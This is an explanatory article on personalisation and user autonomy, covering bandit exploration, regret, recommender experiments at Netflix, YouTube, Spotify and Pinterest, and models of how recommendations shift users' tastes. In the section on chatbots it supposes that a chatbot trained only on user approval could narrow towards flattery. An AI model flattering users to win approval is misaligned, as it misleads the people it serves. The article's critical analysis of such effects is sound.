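# Personalisation and User Autonomy in Adaptive Systems

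## What adaptive systems do and what is at stake for their users

An adaptive system is software or a robot that changes its behaviour towards a user based on what it has learned about that user. Streaming services use what they learn to order their catalogues, some health apps use it to choose reminders, and many chatbots carry notes from one conversation into the next. Fitting content, advice or an interface to one individual is usually called personalisation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, describe it as a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing on Netflix came from titles that the service had recommended. A system that selects so much of what people see can help them get what they want, but it can also affect what they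 want and how they decide. It therefore bears on their autonomy, which is their capacity to form their own preferences and to decide and act on them.

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes personalisation from customisation, where the user picks the settings, and from simple reaction to the surroundings. A robot can turn to face whoever is speaking without knowing anything about that person, but a robot tutor that changes its feedback to suit one child's pace needs a user model, which is a stored or inferred description of that child's preferences, habits or abilities.

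### The four-step cycle

Personalised systems generally run a loop in which they collect data about the user, update the user model, choose an intervention and observe the response, which becomes data for the next round. An intervention is anything the system chooses to show, ask, say or withhold that could affect the user, so adding a song to a playlist and leaving one out are both interventions.

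On Monday evening, a hypothetical music app records that a listener, Ruth, played two piano albums to the end and skipped a rock song after ten seconds. It raises its estimate of how much she likes piano music and lowers its estimate for rock. On Tuesday it fills her home screen with four piano albums and one album by a jazz trio, which it includes because it has no data on her taste in jazz. Ruth plays the jazz album. The app records that, and on Wednesday it gives jazz more space on her home screen.

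The app never had access to Ruth's taste itself, only to what she did with the albums in front of her. Playing the trio might mean that she likes jazz, or that she was cooking and let the first thing on the screen run. The jazz album also did two jobs, since it gave Ruth something to hear and gave the app information. An intervention chosen wholly or partly to learn how the user responds is exploration. The four piano albums were exploitation, the use of what the system has already learned to choose what currently looks best for the user. (Engineers often balance the two with a family of methods called bandit algorithms.)

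In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for high-school students in Taipei who were learning to program in Python. It collected the students' code edits, their attempts at each problem and their conversations with a chatbot tutor. Its user model held three estimates per student: how well they performed at the start of a module, the best performance they could reach, and how fast they improved with practice. The system intervened by setting the difficulty of the next problem at one of four levels. It then revised its estimates based on how many serious attempts the student needed and how good the conversation with the chatbot was.

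Ontañón and Zhu (2021) point out in *The Personalization Paradox* that a personalised system adapts in pursuit of some goal, and that it usually tries to affect the user's behaviour to reach it. Designers can choose learning, exercise or hours of listening as the goal, and the mechanism looks much the same in each case.

### What users gain

The plainest benefit of personalisation in a large catalogue is that users spend less time searching. Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million Netflix users. They estimated that recommending by popularity alone would cut engagement by 12%, that returning to the personalised method Netflix used ten years earlier would cut it by 4%, and that either change would make viewing less varied. Most of the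 extra viewing that recommendations produced came from matching titles to the right people, and much less came from simply showing titles on the screen.

These are estimates from a model, although the team, most of them Netflix employees, checked the model against an experiment that randomly altered recommendations. The larger worry is that engagement only measures whether people watch. They may watch more because they found better films or because the next episode was hard to resist, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

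In health, it is easier to see how personalisation benefits the user. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) tested text messages about walking with people who had diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received daily messages, with an algorithm choosing the type and time of day for each person. A second group received messages picked at random from the same stock, and a third received only a weekly question about their mood. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 19% in the adaptive group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the weekly-question group. The analysis covered 168 people, well short of the planned 276. The algorithm also picked "no message" much less often than random selection did, so part of the difference may come from more messages rather than better-fitting ones.

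The Taipei tutor gives a cleaner comparison. Chung and colleagues gave all 770 students in their analysis the same five-month course and the same chatbot. They randomly assigned the students to get problems either in an adaptive order or in a fixed order from easy to hard. The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI help. That modest gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile, and it took no extra teaching time.

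The obvious benefit of a chatbot with memory is that users don't have to repeat themselves. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people who wrote to an AI diary companion over four months. When a user referred back to an earlier conversation, satisfaction with the session was 0.56 standard deviations higher if the reply picked up the reference than if it missed it. This is a correlation over 48 sessions, so it does not prove that the memory caused the satisfaction. Such moments were also rare, about one in every 73 user messages, and giving the chatbot more memory on top of a summary of past conversations did not raise satisfaction overall.

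Memory can also hold data that the user never typed. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared a stress-support chatbot that remembered sleep, heart and activity data from a ring with one that remembered only conversations. Of those with the ring, 44.4% praised the personalisation, against 14.3% of the others. But there were only 60 participants, the researchers did not assign them at random, and stress did not fall significantly more in one group than in the other.

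Larger tests suggest that people can feel a chatbot knows them without getting better help from it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to five days of relationship advice from a chatbot with or without personal information about them. People clearly noticed the personalisation but did not find the personalised versions more useful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), under ordinary instructions to the chatbot, annotators preferred the answer that drew on personal memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9%. In *PRISM-X*, where 530 people talked to several models without knowing which was which, Kirk and colleagues found that training a model on a person's own past ratings added only a little to training it on ratings pooled from a diverse group. So far, the case for chatbots collecting a lot of information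 about each user is weaker than the popularity of memory features suggests.

### What autonomy requires

An adaptive system can help users walk more, get better exam marks and find good films, yet leave them with less control over their own choices. People decide autonomously when the preferences behind the decision are their own, they have adequate options, and nobody manipulates the decision. Philosophical theories of autonomy explain this in competing ways, but the music app example is enough to show the basic idea.

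Ruth's taste for jazz is her own if she hears some and it grows on her, but less clearly so if she comes to like it because the app has stopped offering anything else. Her options are adequate as long as she can easily reach the rest of the catalogue, which a good search box may ensure even when the home screen is narrow. Manipulation, as Andriella and colleagues define it, exploits people's thinking or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or the designer's objectives. The app would be manipulating Ruth if it detected that she cannot stop listening when she feels low, and queued sad songs then to lengthen the session.

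In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) uses a shorter list from biomedical ethics: liberty, which is independence from controlling influences, and agency, which is the capacity for intentional action. Varshney concludes that recommender systems, which select what to show each user, deprive people of liberty and often of agency. That conclusion seems too quick, because friends and newspapers also influence what people come across, and hardly anyone thinks that a good record shop takes away its customers' liberty. Whether a recommender does so must depend on how it influences users and what they can do about it.

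Personalisation can also add to autonomy. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model that treats everyone alike still reflects the people whose ratings its developers used to train it. In one case, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the ratings. When researchers asked one such model what a wedding looks like, its answer favoured Western customs. A personalised model could start from the user's own customs. Users who can adapt a tool to their own goals and values are less bound by defaults that somebody else chose.

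Kirk and colleagues say that the argument depends on how power is distributed between the algorithm and the user, and on sufficient protections for the personal data that the provider collects. The argument is strongest when users adapt the system themselves. If the system infers their goals instead, it must infer them accurately and let users correct the inference.

*How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) describes one system for which the argument looks sound. The software reminds people with cognitive disabilities of daily tasks such as taking medication, and learns from their responses when to prompt them. A patient can decline a prompt, and the software will offer it again later. Somebody who wants to keep to a schedule but cannot remember it has more control over their day with this tool.

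### Autonomy and privacy

Privacy and autonomy are different, though people often express worries about personalisation as worries about data. Privacy concerns who has information about a person and what they may do with it, while autonomy concerns the person's preferences and decisions. A music app could keep a user's whole listening history on her own phone, where no one else sees it, and still arrange her home screen to keep her listening past midnight.

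An organisation can also seriously violate people's privacy without trying to change what they want or choose. Floridi and colleagues recount that in 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had broken data protection law by giving patient details to Google DeepMind for work on a system to diagnose acute kidney injury. The trust had not adequately informed the patients.

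Privacy and autonomy affect each other. A detailed user model makes it easier to find the moment when someone will give in, and people who suspect someone is watching may choose differently. Still, a rule that protects one can leave the other unprotected.

### The tension and its name

A system needs information about a user to fit them better, and the most informative data often come from interventions. A record of what Ruth already plays, for example, reveals little about how she would respond to music she has never heard. Floridi and colleagues note that a strategy with no interventions leaves autonomy untouched but may not yield the information that later interventions need, while a strategy that intrudes too much may lead the user to reject the technology altogether. Interventions can also change the preferences that the system is trying to learn. The walking trial shows how hard it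 is to separate learning from influence. The algorithm began with a random message for each patient, and every message after that was both a further test of what worked on that patient and an attempt to get them to walk more.

Ontañón and Zhu use the term "personalisation paradox" for the conflict between modelling a user and adapting to the same user. They imagine a Netflix customer whom the user model wrongly classes as interested only in science fiction. The service recommends nothing else, the customer watches some of it for lack of other choices, and the viewing record then seems to confirm the mistake. In advertising research, the same term refers to a privacy problem in which personalisation can make people feel vulnerable, so that fewer of them take up the offer. Better data protection might solve that problem, but it would not correct the mistake in the Netflix example.

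## Why a system has to act on people to learn about them

A streaming service that recommends only science fiction never learns how its customer would have responded to a comedy. Every adaptive system has this gap in its data, because it can observe people's responses only to what it shows them. If a music app plays Ruth a jazz track at eight o'clock, it can record whether she skips it, but nobody can know whether she would have skipped the folk song it could have played instead.

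Statisticians call these missing responses counterfactuals, and more data of the same kind does not supply them. After a thousand more jazz tracks, the app would have an excellent estimate of how often Ruth enjoys jazz but still no data on whether she enjoys folk. It can use data from other listeners, since people who share her taste in jazz may also share her taste in folk. But somebody has to hear the folk song first, and the other listeners also hear mostly what the app selects for them. Chen and Hegde (2025), in *Where to Explore*, describe the result as presentation bias, meaning that what people watch depends too much on what the system shows them and too little on what suits them.

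### Bandits and regret

The standard mathematical model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown average payouts. Each turn, the gambler pulls one arm and sees only what that machine pays. In a recommender, the arms are the things it could show, and the payout (or reward) is a number, such as 1 if the user enjoys a song and 0 if she does not.

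Regret is the usual measure of what learning costs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, define it as the expected total reward from always pulling the best arm, minus the expected total that the algorithm gets. Suppose Ruth enjoys jazz 60% of the time and folk 70% of the time. Somebody who knew this would play only folk. Each jazz track therefore costs 0.1 enjoyed songs on average, and an app that plays jazz 200 times has a regret of 20 enjoyed songs. (A real listener would tire of endless folk. The basic model assumes fixed tastes, although Liu and colleagues found that people's ratings of comics depended on the order in which they read them, even within half an hour.)

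The app does not have the two percentages. Suppose it tries each genre once and then always plays the one with the better record. With probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the jazz track succeeds and the folk song fails. Folk then has a record of zero out of one. Jazz has at least one success, so its average may fall towards 60% but can never reach zero, and the app never plays folk again. For as long as Ruth uses the app, she enjoys on average 100 fewer songs in every thousand plays. The developers could not detect this loss from the data, which would show a listener enjoying most of her music.

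The true figure is higher than 18%. Both first tries fail 12% of the time, and the system then stays permanently with whichever genre succeeds next, which is jazz in nearly half of those cases.

A "greedy" algorithm always picks what currently looks best. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, state the general result that, with some constant probability, such an algorithm keeps losing a constant amount in every round. Greedy algorithms still work well in many applications, particularly where users differ enough to supply varied data without deliberate testing.

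### Three ways to explore

To avoid getting stuck, an algorithm must sometimes play the genre that looks worse. The best-known rules for doing this give listeners quite different experiences. Suppose Ruth likes folk more than jazz but, by bad luck, has so far enjoyed only 5 of 10 folk songs and 60 of 100 jazz tracks.

**Epsilon-greedy** picks at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise plays the genre with the best record. If epsilon is 10%, Ruth hears folk in 5% of plays, because the other half of the random picks land on jazz. Her listening stays mostly familiar, with an occasional odd track. Unless the engineers lower epsilon over time, one play in twenty will still go to jazz years later, when the data leave no doubt that she prefers folk. Chen and Hegde add that the random picks don't take into account which estimates are uncertain, so the system can waste them on things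 the user almost certainly dislikes.

**Upper confidence bound**, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and plays the option with the highest total. In the classic version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number of plays of that option. Jazz scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91 and folk scores 0.50 + 0.97 = 1.47, so the app plays folk. It keeps playing folk until folk's bonus has shrunk enough for jazz to score higher, which would take almost 50 songs in a row if Ruth went on enjoying half of them. Engineers can use a smaller bonus to shorten such runs, but UCB always gives a larger bonus to options that the system has tried less.

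**Thompson sampling** keeps a range of plausible averages for each option instead of a single number. At each turn it draws one value at random from each range, plays the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's range after the response. The range for jazz is narrow and centred near 60%, while the range for folk is wide and centred on 50%. Folk wins the draw about one time in four, so Ruth hears a mixture. The share of folk rises if she likes it and falls if she does not. Chen and Hegde point out that, in practice, designers have difficulty controlling, or even stating, how much such a system explores.

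In the worst case, regret must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of plays. UCB and Thompson sampling roughly achieve that rate, so a hundred times as many plays leads to about ten times as much regret. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed epsilon does worse, because its regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

Liu and colleagues tested these rules on 316 online workers, who each read 50 comics from five genres and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Total ratings averaged 324 under UCB, 312 under Thompson sampling and 308 under epsilon-greedy, against 319 for people who picked the genres themselves. But 80% of the epsilon-greedy group said the sequence had captured their preferences well, compared with 75% under UCB and 73% under Thompson sampling. Each algorithm had only about 40 readers, and the researchers call this comparison exploratory, so the ranking could easily change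 in a larger trial. The result is still a reason not to treat the reward an algorithm collects as the user's own judgement of it.

### The price of certainty

If Ruth enjoys 70% of folk songs and 60% of songs in the other genre, the app would need to play about 350 songs of each to be confident that she prefers folk. This number comes from the standard formula, (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1², for a conventional test with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (80% power). At 20 songs a day, the test would take five weeks, and Ruth would enjoy about 35 fewer songs than if the app had played only folk.

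The number of trials needed depends heavily on the gap. Telling 60% from 90% would take fewer than 30 trials of each genre, while telling 65% from 70% would take nearly 1,400. But small gaps also matter least to the listener, and a bandit algorithm shifts its plays as the evidence builds up, before the difference is certain.

Services can also spread the testing across users by pooling data, so that 700 listeners hear one test song each instead of one listener hearing 700. Ruth may then sit through a new song that she dislikes, while only later listeners benefit from what the app learned. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one.

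Raghavan and colleagues also show that pooling can hurt a whole group. In a stylised example based on driving directions, a minority of drivers has only a small, fixed regret when a standard UCB algorithm runs on them alone. When the algorithm runs on everyone, the minority's regret grows with the square root of the number of users. A slight change to the example reverses the result, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee the minority the better of the two outcomes in every case.

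### The value of information

Decision theorists value a piece of information by how much it improves later choices. They take the expected result of the best choice with the information and subtract the expected result of the best choice without it. Information that would not change any choice has no value in this sense.

Suppose that Ruth has never heard fado, a melancholy Portuguese style of song. Her user model assigns a 20% chance to her enjoying every fado song and an 80% chance to her enjoying none. Real tastes are less simple, but under this assumption one song is enough to find out. Playing it gives an average of 0.2 enjoyed songs, against 0.7 for folk, so the app gives up 0.5 enjoyed songs on average by testing. There is a one in five chance that Ruth likes fado, in which case the app can play it from then on and raise her enjoyment from 0.7 to 1 per song. The average gain is therefore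 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per later song. The test is worthwhile if Ruth plays at least nine more songs, but an app that optimises only for the next song will never run it.

A system learns little from a test whose result it can already predict. Information theory measures this in bits. When a response fully reveals a taste, it carries 1 bit if the two answers are equally likely, 0.72 bits if their probabilities are 20% and 80%, as with fado, and 0.08 bits if one answer is 99% certain. The most informative song is therefore the one whose result is hardest to predict.

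However, the app learns much from Ruth's response only when it is unsure of her taste. Once it has a firm estimate that she enjoys 70% of folk songs, her response to the next one is still hard to predict because of chance, but one more yes or no hardly changes the estimate.

People usually choose things they expect to like. A system that tests where its predictions are weakest will often show them something else. The fado song, for example, had an 80% chance of failing. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) gives this mismatch with users' interests as the reason developers regard exploration as a risk to satisfaction. Better engineering can reduce the mismatch but is unlikely to remove it, because a system would learn little from recommending something it was already certain the user would like.

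The calculation also works for any goal the designer picks. If the goal is minutes of listening, it is valuable to know whether Ruth can stop once an album has started after midnight. The most direct way to find out is to start one then, which a friend who cared about her sleep would not do.

Few large services calculate the value of each test explicitly. Chen and Hegde describe active learning, a family of methods that pick items by how much the user's response is expected to improve the model. Researchers have mostly studied these methods in small or simulated settings. Large platforms generally use the cruder bandit rules or set aside some space for experiments.

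### What production recommenders have found

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), which describes live tests on YouTube, defines user exploration as "identifying unknown user interests or introducing users to new interests". This definition covers both discovering a taste and creating one, and readers cannot distinguish the two from the engagement figures that platforms publish.

Much of the early evidence comes from Google. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on an unnamed platform with billions of users. One version of the recommender spread its choices more evenly over the catalogue, which made recommendations more varied but did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of enjoyment. Another version quadrupled the reward whenever a user enjoyed something from a topic they had not touched in the past week.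 It was worse than the existing system at predicting what people would consume in offline tests, but in a six-week live test it significantly improved both the enjoyment measure and the number of days people came back. Users also engaged with more topics, by a margin that widened over time. Rewarding discoveries that people liked seems to have helped much more than adding random variety.

Most experiments of this kind are poorly suited to measuring the long-term benefit of exploration. In an ordinary A/B test, a company randomly splits users into two groups and gives each a different version of the system. If the exploring group helps the system find a good new video, the other group soon gets that video too, and the difference disappears. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative engagement for this reason. They propose designs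 that measure how exploration enlarges the stock of content the system knows about and link that growth to users' long-term experience.

The usual remedy is to split the catalogue as well as the users, so that each group benefits only from its own discoveries. For example, *Online Matching* (2023) divided roughly ten million recently uploaded videos into ten slices and exposed one slice to 6% of user traffic. The system learned about more videos, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%.

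Experiments that split the catalogue between groups of users can reduce the engagement they are meant to measure. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) ran the same recommender in every group and varied only the share of creators whose posts each group could see. Users who could see posts from 10% or 2% of creators engaged less with new content than users who could see 70%. Brief views barely changed, but people finished fewer posts.

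More recent tests have tried to limit the losses from exploration. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used epsilon-greedy to learn the best mix of music and podcasts for each user and moment on Spotify's home page. The system explored in only 1.5% of cases. Mixes chosen uniformly at random worked badly because many strayed too far from what people wanted, so the system explored mixes close to each user's past habits instead. Compared with a method based on 90 days of listening history, it increased minutes streamed by 1.28% and the rate at which people played the podcasts they saw by 36.6%.

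However, the comparison covers the whole system, including its use of time of day and device, so exploration may account for little of the improvement. Another Spotify system improved without any purposeful exploration. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports substantial gains from a two-month test of that system on hundreds of millions of users. The gains came from making better use of early signs that a listener was forming a lasting habit.

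Chen and Hegde come closest to measuring the value of exploratory data. On a streaming service with over 100 million monthly users, they added a row of randomly chosen titles called "Something Completely Different". They placed it far down the home page, in a position that about 10% of sessions reached and that normally brought in about 1% of engagement. Engagement rose by 0.28% with the row and fell by 0.13% when they scattered random titles through the main recommendations instead, but neither change was statistically significant. They then used responses to the random row to find titles that appeal to the same people, and added these to the ordinary recommendations. Engagement rose by 0.94%, a clearly significant increase. The comparison group had no extra source of suggestions, so some of the gain might have come from adding a new source, whether or not it used data from the random row.

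Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, had a language model summarise each person's interests and propose new, related topics. In a test lasting over 30 days on a Google video platform with billions of users, watch time rose by 0.04%, and the number of people with several lasting topics of interest rose by 0.03%. Videos from the proposed topics reached users 41% less often than videos from the summarised interests, but were 13.6% more likely to be watched when they did. A separate ranking stage had already filtered both kinds, so the unfamiliar videos that passed may have been unusually strong.

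*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer comparison at Pinterest, where people save and browse images. One group of users saw only content that predated the experiment. The other group also saw new posts, and the team removed an equal amount of content at random from that group's catalogue so that neither group had more to choose from. Exploring new posts reduced engagement in the short term, but the gain in long-term retention outweighed the loss. The team also corrected its ranking models' bias towards older posts, which reduced the amount of explicit exploration the system needed.

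These results are decent evidence that exploration improves later recommendations and that careful placement keeps short-term losses small. They are weaker evidence that users are better off, because they are based mostly on engagement. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) notes that developers generally treat more exploration as desirable until performance drops sharply, but users may stop benefiting well before that.

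### How chatbots explore

A chatbot has no fixed catalogue to test, since it can word an answer in countless ways. The simplest source of variation is the random draw a language model uses to write. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one at random, so the same question can get a brisk answer one day and a chatty one the next. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, doubling the temperature changes them to 75% and 25%.

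This variation becomes exploration only when the developer uses it to compare how users react to different answers, for example by giving a thumbs-up, complaining, rephrasing the question or ending the conversation. Users usually cannot tell whether the developer is making this comparison.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, used the same source of variety in a video recommender. Their language model ran at a high temperature and made five times as many proposals for new topics as before. A second model, trained on how users had responded to earlier proposals, then picked the most promising. In live tests, users engaged with more topics and finished more of the recommended videos. When the team instead trained the first model directly to maximise predicted approval, it collapsed into repeating a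 few high-scoring words such as "cat" and "toys". A chatbot that learns only from approval could similarly narrow its responses, for example towards flattery.

Some chatbots occasionally show two answers side by side and ask which is better. This partly fills the gap in the data, because the user responds to two alternatives for the same request. Wang and colleagues contrast these explicit comparisons with clicks and viewing time, which are noisier signs of what people want. But a comparison shows only which answer looks better on reading. If Ruth asks how to settle a quarrel with her sister and prefers the answer that takes her side, nobody learns how the conversation would have gone if she had followed the other advice. She also has to read a second answer, and if the developer pools her choice with other users' choices, most of the benefit goes to them.

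When a system asks a follow-up question, the user can see that it is exploring. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for help planning a weekend away, and its model of her leaves eight kinds of trip equally likely. A yes-or-no question that splits them evenly, such as whether she wants to be near the sea, leaves four. Two more questions that each halve the remaining options leave one. A question she would answer the same way for every trip, such as whether she would like to have a nice time, rules out none. Each question takes her time, so it is worth asking only if the answer could change the plan enough to matter to her.

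## How learning about preferences can change them

Bandit algorithms treat Ruth's tastes as fixed, but tastes change, partly because of what people hear. A preference shift is a change over time in what a user wants or likes. When a system's own interventions cause this shift, it changes the preferences it is measuring.

### Self-reinforcing loops and moving targets

Ontañón and Zhu describe two forms of this problem. In a self-reinforcing loop, users come to behave as the user model predicted, even if the prediction was initially wrong. The Netflix customer who is offered only science fiction, for example, ends up watching it. With a moving target, the model is accurate at first, but adaptation makes it out of date. In their example, a customer prefers science fiction when the service offers her a wide range of genres, but may start to want documentaries once science fiction fills her screen.

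A self-reinforcing loop, in which a system shifts users' preferences towards its own predictions, makes those predictions more accurate. Developers may take the improvement as proof that the model was right from the start. They have a better chance of noticing when preferences shift away from the predictions, because accuracy then falls.

A loop can change people's behaviour without changing their preferences, or it can change both. The Netflix customer may still prefer comedies and go back to them when they reappear. But Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that although preferences guide behaviour, behaviour often comes first and creates new preferences. They add that people tend to prefer activities that are easy for them. Somebody who watches fifty science-fiction films because they are on the home screen gets to know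 the genre, follows the plots with less effort and may become a fan. Her viewing record could look the same as that of a customer who still prefers comedies.

Loops can form even when the system is not mistaken about the user. Ontañón and Zhu cite an experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote shorter and more predictable text when software suggested their next words. If a keyboard app learned from this writing, the writing would confirm the app's suggestions.

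Some systems deliberately change the users they model. If an exercise app gets an inactive person to walk every day, its user model may still describe that person as inactive.

### A model of taste that follows recommendations

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analysed mathematically what happens when recommendations shape taste. They assume that people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike, a tendency known as biased assimilation. Earlier researchers used the same assumption to study how opinions polarise when everyone sees the same media.

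In the model, a list of numbers, or vector, p describes the user's taste, and another vector q describes each item. Every vector has length 1. The user's affinity for an item is pᵀq, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. It runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for complete dislike, and the system observes it as a rating or as viewing time. After each item, the user's taste changes to

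p + η(pᵀq)q,

and the model then divides this vector by its own length, so that it has length 1 again. The number η (eta) sets how impressionable the user is.

Suppose Ruth's taste vector has only two entries, jazz and folk, and starts at (0.5, 0.87). A pure jazz album is (1, 0), so her affinity for it is 0.5. If η is 0.1, hearing the album adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the jazz entry, making the vector (0.55, 0.87). Its length is now 1.026, and dividing by that gives (0.54, 0.84).

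If the app keeps playing pure jazz, her affinity a after t albums follows the equation

1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1).

The bracket on the right starts at 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. Ten albums multiply it by 1.1^(−20), or about 0.149, which leaves 0.446. Her affinity for jazz is then 1/√1.446, or about 0.83, and after twenty albums it is 0.97. (Dean and Morgenstern's summary of this result prints the exponent as −t, but the derivation in their proof gives −2t.)

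Ruth starts by preferring folk. By the sixth album she prefers jazz, and by the tenth her affinity for folk has fallen from 0.87 to 0.56, although the app has played her no folk. It falls because of the rescaling, which means one taste can grow only at the expense of others. Real listeners can come to like both more. If her affinity for jazz had started at −0.5, the same ten albums would have lowered it to −0.83.

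In this model, high ratings alone cannot show whether the app found Ruth's taste or replaced it. If a perfect match scores 1 per album, playing jazz forever loses a total of about 4.5 points, however long she listens. Her average rating over the first hundred albums would be about 0.95. The developers would see a very satisfied jazz listener and could reasonably conclude that the app had found her taste, when it had replaced it. An app that played folk from the start would also have earned excellent ratings.

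Dean and Morgenstern show that the system needs to learn almost nothing to do this well. It can take two items that point in roughly opposite directions and show one for a while. If the ratings add up to a positive number, it keeps showing that item. Otherwise, it switches permanently to the other. Regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of showings, even when the ratings are noisy. A system built to maximise ratings would have no reason to learn what Ruth liked best at the start.

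The model also predicts that people's tastes will become less varied. If the app gives each listener the nearest item in a small catalogue, a thousand slightly different tastes converge on a few albums. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse and distinguish it from polarisation, in which a whole population moves to two opposite poles.

Dean and Morgenstern assumed the update rule and did not fit it to data on real listeners, so it is not evidence that ten albums are enough to convert a folk fan. The point about ratings only requires that recommendations can shift people's tastes towards what is recommended, even slightly. If they can, good ratings could come from a system that found a preference or from one that produced it.

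A system that learns gradually can sometimes succeed even if it wrongly assumes that tastes are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) modelled a bandit algorithm whose users drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the algorithm still learned what the population preferred. The balance between exploration and exploitation strongly affected where people's tastes ended up, and algorithms that exploited more could polarise them. Exploration interferes with what people hear in the short run, but in this model it can also stop the system from narrowing their tastes.

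### Recovering a taste and holding it still

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a system can sometimes work out what a user liked before it started measuring. Each item it shows changes the user's taste by a known rule, and the system has a record of what it showed, so it can calculate backwards to the original taste.

Suppose the app plays Ruth one jazz album and then one folk album, and she rates them 0.5 and 0.844. The jazz album had already shifted her taste by the time she rated the folk album, so a naive app that recorded 0.844 as her original affinity for folk would underestimate it. The first rating is enough to calculate the shift. The rescaling divided her folk entry by 1.026, so multiplying 0.844 by 1.026 gives her original affinity for folk, 0.866.

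In general, a system can recover a user's initial taste from their ratings only if the items it shows cover every dimension of taste. A system that played only jazz could not recover the other dimensions of a listener's taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that when this condition holds, the ratings distinguish the user's initial taste from all others close to it. The proof does not rule out a quite different initial taste that would produce the same ratings. It also requires noise-free ratings and a known update rule, and Dean and Morgenstern leave the design of a practical estimation method to future work. The calculation would be far less reliable with real people, who rate inconsistently and whose impressionability is unknown.

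They also ask whether a system can keep recommending things people like without changing their preferences. They replace the usual reward with one that measures how close the user's current taste is to their initial taste. Repeatedly showing the available item closest to the user's taste fails under this measure because, unless the item matches that taste exactly, each showing shifts their taste towards it, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of showings.

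A random mix can do much better. Ruth's taste of (0.5, 0.87) lies halfway between a pure folk album, (0, 1), and a mostly jazz album with some folk, (0.87, 0.5). Her affinity for each is 0.87. Repeating either album would shift her taste towards it. If the app instead picks one at random with equal probability each time, the shifts cancel on average, and the mix tends to bring her taste back after a chance run of one album.

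Not every balanced selection keeps a user's taste steady. If the app played only one pure jazz album and one pure folk album, no mix of the two would keep Ruth's taste where it is. If it played one more often, her taste would drift all the way to that album, and if it played both equally, nothing would bring her back after a chance run of jazz. With albums even further apart, she would come to love one and reject the other. For two albums equally far to either side of a user's taste, the method works only if the user's affinity for each is above about 0.71. The items therefore have to be fairly close to what the person already likes, as well as varied.

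For larger catalogues, the calculation uses the matrix Σ = Σᵢ αᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ, where αᵢ is the probability of showing item i. The user's taste converges on this matrix's dominant eigenvector, the direction it stretches most. If the catalogue is rich enough, designers can choose the probabilities to make this direction match the user's initial taste. Standard optimisation software can check whether suitable probabilities exist. The guarantee holds with high probability if the user becomes less impressionable over time, meaning that η falls. If η never falls, each new item keeps shifting the taste slightly, although small values of η keep it close to its starting point most of the time.

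The mix also depends on knowing the user's initial taste, which is the hardest part to recover in practice. Keeping a taste from changing does not always serve the user either, since Ruth might be glad to grow into jazz.

### Fifty comics in half an hour

Liu and colleagues used their comics experiment to test whether tastes stay fixed, as well as to compare bandit algorithms. Two groups read the same comics in different fixed orders. The comics came from five genres: family, office, gag, conservative political and liberal political. One group of 40 people cycled through the genres, reading one comic from each before starting again. The other group, of 38 people, read ten comics from one genre, then ten from the next, and so on. If tastes were fixed, the average score for each genre should have been about the same in both groups.

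The group that alternated between genres averaged 0.57 points higher on the nine-point scale for liberal political comics (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), 0.45 points higher for conservative political comics and 0.29 points higher for family comics. For office and gag comics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

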